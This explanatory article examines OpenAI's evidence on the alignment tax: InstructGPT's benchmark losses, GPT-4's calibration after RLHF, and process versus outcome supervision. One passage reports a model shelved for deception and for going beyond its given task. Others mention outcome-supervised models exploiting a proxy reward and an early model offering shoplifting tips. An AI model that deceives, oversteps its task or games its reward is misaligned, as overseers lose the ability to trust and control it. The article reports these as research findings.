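# OpenAI's evidence and statements on the alignment tax, from InstructGPT to the Model Spec

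## The alignment tax in InstructGPT and the pretraining-mix fix

An alignment tax is what a developer loses by making an AI model behave as intended, usually performance on tasks people care about. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before alignment training, minus its score afterwards. A negative tax means that the training improved the model's score. OpenAI measured an alignment tax in InstructGPT, a set of language models that it trained to follow instructions and announced in January 2022. It was concerned about the tax because developers are less likely to use an alignment method that makes models worse at tasks people care about, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022).

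In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, counts development effort and delay as alignment taxes alongside lost capability. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the two main training stages of the largest model used 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days of compute. Together, that is under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3, the model they started from. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.) Leike's rough guess for the total development cost, including researchers and human labellers, was 5–20% of GPT-3's.

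A recent example of delay is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company shelved the model in September after finding what it regarded as high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task given.

The term "alignment tax" is older than InstructGPT. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amanda Askell and colleagues used it in their 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, writing that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". Christiano and Askell both co-authored the InstructGPT paper.

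### How OpenAI trained the models

GPT-3 is a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text mostly from the internet. Such a model often continues an instruction instead of carrying it out. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more writing prompts. To correct this, they trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three steps.

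The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers or from the contractors themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.

OpenAI next trained a reward model, a second model that scores answers. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. The reward model learned to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of two gives about 88%.

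The third step was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model wrote an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely. One prompt, one answer and one score make an episode, and OpenAI ran 256,000 of them. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

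$$
E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{RL}}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, E_{x \sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]
$$

Here $\pi^{RL}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. The first term is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model gives an answer a much higher probability than the supervised model does. Without this penalty, training can drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength and is 0.02 by default.

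The last term is the ordinary next-token objective, applied to text from GPT-3's original training data and weighted by $\gamma$. It does not use human feedback. Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives plain PPO, and setting it to 27.8 gives PPO-ptx, the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT. The fix required more compute because OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every episode, which doubled the training time.

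During training, the contractors prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAI did not teach the models to refuse anything. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the 175B InstructGPT offered tips such as switching bar codes. The losses below are therefore a tax on instruction-following, and they provide very little evidence of how much safety rules would reduce performance.

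### The benchmark losses

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and models fine-tuned from it on public language benchmarks, both zero-shot, where the model gets an instruction and a question, and few-shot, where it also gets some worked examples first. The losses that concerned them most were on four benchmarks. SQuADv2 tests reading comprehension and includes some questions that the passage doesn't answer. DROP requires counting or comparison over a passage, for example to find which age group in a city was the second largest. Both are scored by word overlap with the correct answer. The third benchmark is French-to-English translation, scored by similarity to a reference translation. The fourth is HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text.

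The table below gives the scores for the 175B models. The last column is the gain from PPO to PPO-ptx as a share of the drop from GPT-3 to PPO.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
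| French–English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
| French–English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.807 | 168% |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 | 191% |

Plain PPO cut GPT-3's zero-shot score by about a third on SQuADv2 and by more than half on DROP. Adding the pretraining mix recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation and raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but it barely changed the zero-shot DROP score.

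Part of the zero-shot loss on DROP is plausibly due to format, which would help explain why scores are so much better with examples. The correct answers are a few words long, and a model that has learned to write helpful replies to customers may lose points for extra words even when it has understood the passage. Four worked passages show the model what kind of answer is expected. The supervised model's scores fit this explanation. SFT alone had already cut the zero-shot DROP score to 15.79, but with examples the same model scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3. Format cannot explain all of the loss, though, because plain PPO still lost 7.5 points with examples.

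OpenAI started PPO from a different model than the supervised one that scored 15.79 on DROP. The supervised model went through the contractors' answers 16 times, while the starting model for PPO went through them twice, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The starting model might have scored higher on DROP, so the 15.79 doesn't quite show that imitation did most of the harm and reinforcement learning added only a little.

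The fix looks weaker in the smaller models. At 1.3B, the zero-shot SQuADv2 score fell from 51.97 to 45.37 under PPO and barely recovered with the pretraining mix, to 45.46. At 6B, the mix left zero-shot SQuADv2 almost unchanged (from 47.42 to 47.23) and lowered DROP from 12.34 to 10.64. In few-shot tests, though, both sizes recovered most or all of their SQuADv2 loss. The 78% in the table is therefore a result for one model size, and the evidence that PPO-ptx works as a general fix comes mainly from the few-shot tests.

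The alignment tax in InstructGPT was a mix of gains and losses across tasks. Under plain PPO, the 175B model's zero-shot score on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 0.563 to 0.704. News summarisation also improved.

The pretraining mix also reduced some of the alignment gains. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 25.1% of the 175B GPT-3's answers were both true and informative. PPO raised this to 75.2% and PPO-ptx to 68.9%, so adding the mix lost about an eighth of the gain. The size of this effect depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to avoid myths and to decline to comment when unsure, PPO scored 58.8% and PPO-ptx only 31.5%. With that instruction and no sample questions, PPO-ptx scored higher than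 PPO. These scores come from an automatic grader, and Ouyang and colleagues concede in the paper's acknowledgements that the automatic metrics overstated the PPO models' gains, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Some loss is unsurprising, since GPT-3's training text also contains the misconceptions, and the researchers warn that the mix may bring back undesirable behaviour present in that text.

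### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

If performance drops because training moves the model too far from GPT-3, raising $\beta$ to hold it closer might be a simpler fix. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on the 1.3B model, with no pretraining text and with GPT-3 as the reference model. Even with $\beta$ at 2.0, 100 times the default, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. In a separate test with the pretraining mix, human ratings were best with $\beta$ at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both zero and 2.0.

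This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to customers' prompts, most of which ask for things like stories, ideas or rewrites. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on those answers and still change on reading-comprehension passages, which may never appear among the prompts. Raising $\beta$ restricts the model more on customers' prompts, where it is supposed to change, and adds no information about other kinds of text. The pretraining term adds text from across GPT-3's training data. The researchers similarly concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical for keeping the base model's abilities.

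OpenAI chose $\gamma$ by trying a range of values. On the 1.3B model, any value of 20 or more recovered the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. Larger values also lowered the reward, and the weight needed varied by task. The value of 27.8 was a compromise that seemed to work at all three model sizes, and human ratings hardly changed with the exact setting. OpenAI used SQuADv2 and DROP to develop the fix, so recovery on them is weaker evidence than recovery on translation and HellaSwag, which were not used in the search.

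Mixing in pretraining data also worked less well as training continued. OpenAI trained the 1.3B model for 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with three random seeds. Early in training the model was better than GPT-3 on both SQuADv2 and DROP, but by the end it was slightly worse on both. At that size, longer training brought no benefit that would have justified the decline, so OpenAI lost nothing by stopping at 256,000 episodes. But a developer with a reason to train longer should expect a different alignment tax, because the tax depends on when training stops.

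### How low the tax was

Ouyang and colleagues call their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". That is fair for compute, but for capability it depends on the test. With worked examples in the prompt, InstructGPT was level with GPT-3 on SQuADv2, ahead on HellaSwag, and 5 to 8% behind on DROP and translation, which most developers would call a low tax. Without examples, which is how most people use an assistant, it was 7% behind on SQuADv2, 12% behind on translation and 45% behind on DROP. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT still lags on SQuADv2, DROP and translation. OpenAI was less careful in its public announcement, writing that "we don’t have to compromise on GPT‑3’s capabilities", as measured by academic evaluations, which the DROP score contradicts.

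The best argument on OpenAI's side is that the benchmarks measure the wrong things. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. On customers' own prompts, contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. If the tax is a loss on tasks people care about, it was negative for most of these customers, as Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

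This argument is mostly right, with two reservations. First, OpenAI trained the model to satisfy contractors' preferences, so it was likely to win on that measure, although contractors who had produced none of the training data did agree. Second, an average over customers hides the effect on a customer who needs numbers extracted from documents and would have noticed the difference on DROP. The adoption argument is about that customer. Leike suggests a more direct measure, the extra computing a developer must use when running the aligned model to match the base model's performance. If the aligned model always needs two attempts to match the base model's one, the tax is 100%. Benchmark scores can't be converted into such a figure, so the size of InstructGPT's tax in money remains unknown.

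Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reported that alignment training improved performance on almost all their language evaluations. They also used RLHF, so the method does not always cause large losses. Their base models and feedback data differed from OpenAI's, and either could explain the different results. Model size alone does not seem to explain them, because OpenAI's larger models lost more under plain PPO, contrary to Askell and colleagues' earlier suggestion that larger models would lose less. Zero-shot SQuADv2 scores fell by 6.6 points at 1.3B, 11.2 at 6B and 20.6 at 175B.

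Later measurements on open models are just as uneven. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) compares weaker and stronger alignment settings on two small models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 57.0 to 54.7, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which fits Llama's 2.3-point drop much better than Qwen's 16.7-point drop. TruthfulQA scores rose by about five to seven points on both models.

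Neither that experiment nor InstructGPT isolates the effect of safety training on general ability. A more relevant result comes from Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that greater safety came with larger losses in general ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) summarises their result and even defines the safety tax as a loss that "inevitably" follows from such training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more cautiously ties the known trade-offs to particular training and evaluation protocols, and treats them as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together without assuming that improving one must reduce the other. InstructGPT's HellaSwag scores support the cautious view, though only for instruction-following.

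## GPT-4's exam scores and calibration before and after RLHF

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023), OpenAI compared the GPT-4 base model with the version trained with RLHF. OpenAI had also taught the RLHF version to refuse some requests, so the comparison covers some safety training, which the InstructGPT tests did not. The model's average exam score barely changed after RLHF, but its calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy) became clearly worse.

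### Exam scores

OpenAI gave the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams and exam sections, most of them for American high-school students and university applicants. The prompts included worked examples, and each model wrote an explanation before choosing an answer. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training (all training after the base model) "does not substantially alter base model capability".

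Scores on individual exams changed much more than the overall average did. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and the average size of the change, up or down, was 5.5 points. The table shows the six largest gains and the six largest losses.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% | +13.4 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 |
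| USNCO (chemistry olympiad) | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| AP Physics 2 | 62.2% | 71.1% | +8.9 |
| AP English Literature | 63.6% | 69.1% | +5.5 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | −5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% | −6.3 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3% | 76.7% | −6.6 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% | −8.9 |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% | −13.3 |
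| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.3 |

Many of these changes amount to only a few questions. GPT-4 made three more mistakes on the 44 questions of SAT Writing after RLHF, and got seven more right out of 60 on the USNCO exam. RLHF may still have had some real effect by subject, since scores rose by more than 11 points on both chemistry exams and fell on both economics exams. Math scores were mixed, rising on the GRE and AMC 12 and falling on the SAT and calculus exams.

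Treating the 28 changes as a sample gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the average change. The exams can therefore rule out a large average tax, like the one plain PPO caused on reading comprehension in InstructGPT, but not a loss of about two points.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), mostly by Microsoft researchers, found that the released model did worse than the base model on a larger test in one subject. On MedQA's test set of more than 1,200 US medical licensing questions, the base model scored 86.1% with five worked examples and the released model 81.4%. With that many questions, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's own table shows a smaller drop, from 77.9% to 74.7%, on questions from a self-assessment programme for doctors.

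OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of sampling written answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. That is reasonable for comparing knowledge, but it omits the kind of work people mostly give an assistant. The comparison also used worked examples, which had made InstructGPT's losses look much smaller.

### How to measure calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. In symbols, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$ for every $p$.

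Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. Researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|
$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, and it gets 48 right, or 80%. On the other 40 its average confidence is 60%, and it gets 22 right, or 55%. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

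A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. On a four-option test where each letter is correct equally often, a model that gives every option a 25% probability has an ECE of zero but scores no better than chance.

### GPT-4's loss of calibration

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. It grouped the answer options by the probability the model assigned to their letters (A, B, C or D) and plotted the share that were correct in each group (Figure 8 of the technical report). The base model's plot closely follows the line of perfect calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

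The plot includes all four options for each question, not only the model's choice, which makes the calibration error of 0.074 look less serious than it is. A model that always put 100% on one option and was right 86% of the time, GPT-4's overall MMLU score, would have a gap between confidence and accuracy of 14 points for the chosen options and just under 5 points for the rest. Its ECE over all options would be 0.07. If OpenAI averaged in this way, GPT-4's error after post-training was about as large as that of a model that is always certain. GPT-4 did give some options intermediate probabilities, so the comparison is only rough.

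The released model's probabilities were still useful. In the medical study, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. Answers to which its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Why reward training can cause overconfidence

Suppose a model can't determine which of two answers is right on many similar questions, and answer A is right 70% of the time. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to A. Next-token training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual continuation, so its average loss is $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$. This loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, which matches how often A is right.

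Now suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q = 1$. The model does best by choosing A every time, so its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty.

A KL penalty, which InstructGPT's training used to keep the model near its starting point, limits this. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal odds on A are the starting odds multiplied by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. If the model starts at 70%, a $\beta$ of 1 would move it to 78%, but InstructGPT's default of 0.02 would move it to nearly 100%. These figures only illustrate the incentive, because real reward models score whole answers on a different scale and OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's settings.

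*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for why base models are calibrated. If a base model puts too much total probability on the responses above some probability threshold, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower its training loss. Training should already have made this simple correction if the model is flexible enough to allow it. The argument covers only one threshold at a time, so it doesn't guarantee a low ECE, but Figure 8 fits it well.

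### Calibration and truthfulness

The RLHF training that damaged GPT-4's calibration also made the model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it did much better after RLHF. RLHF had also improved InstructGPT's results on this test. GPT-4 avoided answering with the saying "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", for example, though it still got some details wrong.

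The two results are compatible because accuracy and calibration are different measures. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If training makes it 95% confident and right 80% of the time, it becomes more accurate but less calibrated. Whether this counts as an alignment tax depends on how the model is used. Someone who reads one answer benefits from the extra accuracy, while a company that sends low-confidence answers to a human reviewer may miss more mistakes.

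### Confidence stated in words

Figure 8 measures the model's answer probabilities, which most users never see. A person who thinks A is 80% likely and has to pick one letter will pick A every time, and that isn't dishonest. It matters more to users whether the model gives a sensible figure when asked how sure it is. In early tests of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions, the models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their answer probabilities, often with about half the error.

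Later results show worse calibration. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) reports that the company's models consistently overstated their confidence on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Scale AI measured calibration errors of 83% for OpenAI's o1, 80% for o3-mini, 57% for o4-mini and 34% for o3.

o3 improved partly because its confidence was lower in general. On a set of easy school mathematics problems, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 84%. The other three models were right about as often, with stated confidence of 99% or 100%. None of these tests includes a base model, so they can't show how much of the error comes from post-training.

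### Which stage of training does the damage

OpenAI compared the model only before and after post-training, so its figure can't show the separate effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the figure with the labels "before" and "after" reinforcement learning, which is more specific than OpenAI's caption.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration after each stage of training on LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions caused most of the loss in calibration. The loss was largest with Alpaca, 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 seed tasks. A more varied set written by human volunteers caused less loss, and after one pass through it the model was better calibrated on MMLU than before, though further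 passes reversed this. Reinforcement learning then caused no significant further loss.

This is good evidence that RLHF does not cause all of the loss in calibration, but weaker evidence that RLHF is harmless. For the reinforcement learning stage, Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. Their fine-tuning experiments showed that LoRA protects calibration, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 much more. The model Zhu and colleagues trained had also already lost calibration during supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning may have had less left to damage.

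*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that supervised fine-tuning favours calibration because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, while PPO and two newer methods, GRPO and DPO, damage calibration by optimising for reward. The findings can be reconciled, because next-token loss favours calibrated probabilities on the training text, but a model trained on several passes through a small, repetitive dataset can become overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training can therefore both cause overconfidence, and which matters more probably depends on the data and on how much each stage changes the model.

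### Repairing calibration afterwards

Developers can restore much of the calibration lost in preference training. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which flattens all of a model's probabilities by a single factor chosen on questions with known answers. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested this and two forms of extra fine-tuning on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. All three methods left the models better calibrated than they were after preference training. *Know When You're Wrong* restored a small Qwen3 model's calibration on seven tasks by adding another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

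Corrections also work on confidence stated in words. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, here using 1,000 labelled examples per dataset. This cut GPT-5-mini's ECE from 0.329 to 0.031 on one dataset and from 0.624 to 0.005 on another. Temperature scaling reduced ECE much less, to 0.136 and 0.351 respectively.

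These numbers make the correction look more useful than it was. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, fell from 0.337 to 0.235 on the first dataset, which is only slightly better than the 0.25 a model would score by answering "50%" every time. The model's corrected confidence matched its accuracy on average but gave little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The method also needs labelled examples of the task, which an ordinary chat user can't collect, unlike a company processing thousands of similar documents.

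### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that a calibrated base model must sometimes make things up because some facts follow no pattern that it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but then it no longer matches the distribution of its training text. A developer should therefore want some loss of calibration in this sense.

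Post-training could teach a model to do this, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, which is nine points at a threshold of 90%. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering then earns $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average, which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

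The choice of grading can create an apparent alignment tax. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same research, compares two of its models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The newer model's accuracy is two percentage points lower than o4-mini's. With one point deducted for each mistake, however, it scores −4 per 100 questions, compared with −51 for o4-mini. Most people would prefer the newer model for factual questions, but its caution would look like a loss of capability on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

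Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive to guess exists, but they don't test how much of the problem it causes. Testing this would require training two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. Their account also can't fully explain Figure 8, where the model could only choose among four letters, with no option to abstain.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a similar comparison of base and post-trained versions for any model since GPT-4. Its system card for o1 (2024) reports some scores before and after safety mitigations, but both versions had already gone through reinforcement learning. Its SimpleQA results compare finished models with each other. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues still used the GPT-4 figure from 2023 as evidence that post-training harms calibration.

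## Process supervision and the claim of a negative alignment tax

In May 2023, OpenAI claimed that process supervision, a method for training models in mathematical reasoning, had a negative alignment tax because it was safer than outcome supervision and also performed better. Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared the two on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems whose answers a computer can check.

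### How the experiment worked

A single model, the generator, wrote all the solutions. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned it from the GPT-4 base model on mathematical text, taught it to put each step on a new line, and then left it unchanged. In a procedure called best-of-N, the generator wrote N solutions to each test problem (here 1,860), a reward model ranked them, and a computer graded the top one by its final answer. Every reward model ranked the same solutions, so differences in the score come only from the reward models.

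The outcome reward model learned from 100 solutions to each training problem. A computer marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the model learned to predict that mark. Some marks were misleading because a solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

OpenAI trained the process reward model on labels from people, who marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but unhelpful, or subtly misleading. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI mostly chose solutions that its current process model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because these exposed the model's errors. Only 14% of the labelled solutions ended in a correct answer.

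Labellers stopped at the first mistake, which made the comparison between process and outcome supervision fairer. Both kinds of feedback show that every step of a correct solution is right and that an incorrect solution contains a mistake. The step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

One problem asked for the average score of 30 students, of whom 20 scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. In one solution the generator rewrote 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100, and so answered 83.33 instead of 84. The process model caught the faulty step. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct:

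$$
\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i
$$

If the four steps of a correct solution get probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, the solution's score is their product, 0.89. If the third step is faulty and gets 0.10 instead, the score falls to 0.09. Multiplying slightly favours short solutions, because ten steps at 0.98 give 0.82 and twenty give 0.67. This mattered little in practice, as scoring each solution by the step least likely to be correct gave 77.6% on the test problems, compared with 78.2% for the product.

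### Results

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models on 500 MATH problems held out from training and on recent science and mathematics exams. The exam scores use 100 solutions per question. The table also shows majority voting, which picks the generator's most common answer and needs no reward model.

| Test | Questions | Process model | Outcome model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
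| MATH | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process model solved 29 more MATH problems than the outcome model, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. The AP and AMC exams came out after OpenAI had compiled the generator's pretraining data, so memorised answers can't explain those results. However, the outcome model did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the nine-point gap between the two models on the exams reflects the outcome model's weakness. The process model beat majority voting by 4 to 8 points on the AP exams and by 20 on the AMC.

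### Removing the difference in training data

The outcome reward model's training set was about ten times larger than the process reward model's and consisted of random samples, while OpenAI chose difficult examples for the process model. The outcome model also learned from some solutions that were right by luck. Any of these differences could have affected the gap in performance, and collecting enough human labels to rule them out would have been too expensive.

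Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process model in place of human labellers to train small reward models. They labelled the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, in three ways: with the large model's labels for each step, with its single label for the whole solution, and with an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels produced the best reward models at every size of training set. The large model's whole-solution labels came second and answer checks third.

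The comparison between step labels and whole-solution verdicts is the most informative, because the same judge provided both and the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so learning that a solution is wrong helps little. The comparison is good evidence that locating mistakes produces a better reward model, at least when the judge is another model.

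### From a higher score to a negative tax

OpenAI argues that process supervision is safer because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision uses right answers as a proxy for good behaviour, and a model may learn to exploit the proxy. Process supervision also scored higher than outcome supervision. If the safer method performs better, its alignment tax is negative, and developers have a reason to adopt it even if they don't care about safety. The announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), limits the claim to "at least in the math domain", and both the paper and the announcement say it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

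Process supervision did produce a higher score, but OpenAI was comparing two ways of training a reward model to pick out correct mathematics. The InstructGPT and GPT-4 tests instead compared a model before and after alignment training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) counts the same result as a capability gain, equivalent to using roughly eight times as much training compute. That description seems more natural, unless separate evidence shows that process supervision makes a model safer.

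OpenAI argued for the safety benefit without measuring it. The experiment graded only final answers, so it can't show that the solutions the process model chose had better reasoning. The process model also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag of five colours to Bob's identical bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The generator counted five ways for the bags to end up the same, although Bob has two balls of the matching colour to choose from, and the process model accepted this.

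Errors like this matter more if a developer trains the generator against the reward model, because the generator can learn to produce them. OpenAI deliberately left that step out. Its announcement misleadingly credits process supervision with directly training a model to produce reasoning that people endorse, when only the reward models learned from the step labels. The experiment showed that process supervision helps in choosing between finished solutions, but left open whether a generator trained against such a reward model would reason better or more safely.

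The scores also don't reflect the effort of labeling. OpenAI collected more than a million step labels from people before filtering, while a computer checked the final answers with almost no human effort. Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, had counted development effort as an alignment tax, and by that measure the tax was positive. Lightman and colleagues reply that in fields without checkable answers, a person has to look for the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is right, so both methods would take about the same effort. This is convincing for those fields, but OpenAI had shown a performance gain only on mathematics and science questions with checkable answers.

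### Why an earlier study found no gap

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) had already compared the two methods on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. When reward models ranked solutions from the same fine-tuned generator, the final-answer error was 14.1% with process supervision and 14.8% with outcome supervision. When the researchers also trained the generator against each reward model, the errors were 12.9% and 12.7%, respectively.

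Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of feedback. DeepMind had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, about a fiftieth as many as OpenAI, and OpenAI's small-scale results suggest that a little process supervision performs about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Their explanation is plausible, but DeepMind's problems were also easier, and its process model started from the weights of its outcome model, which would have made the two more alike.

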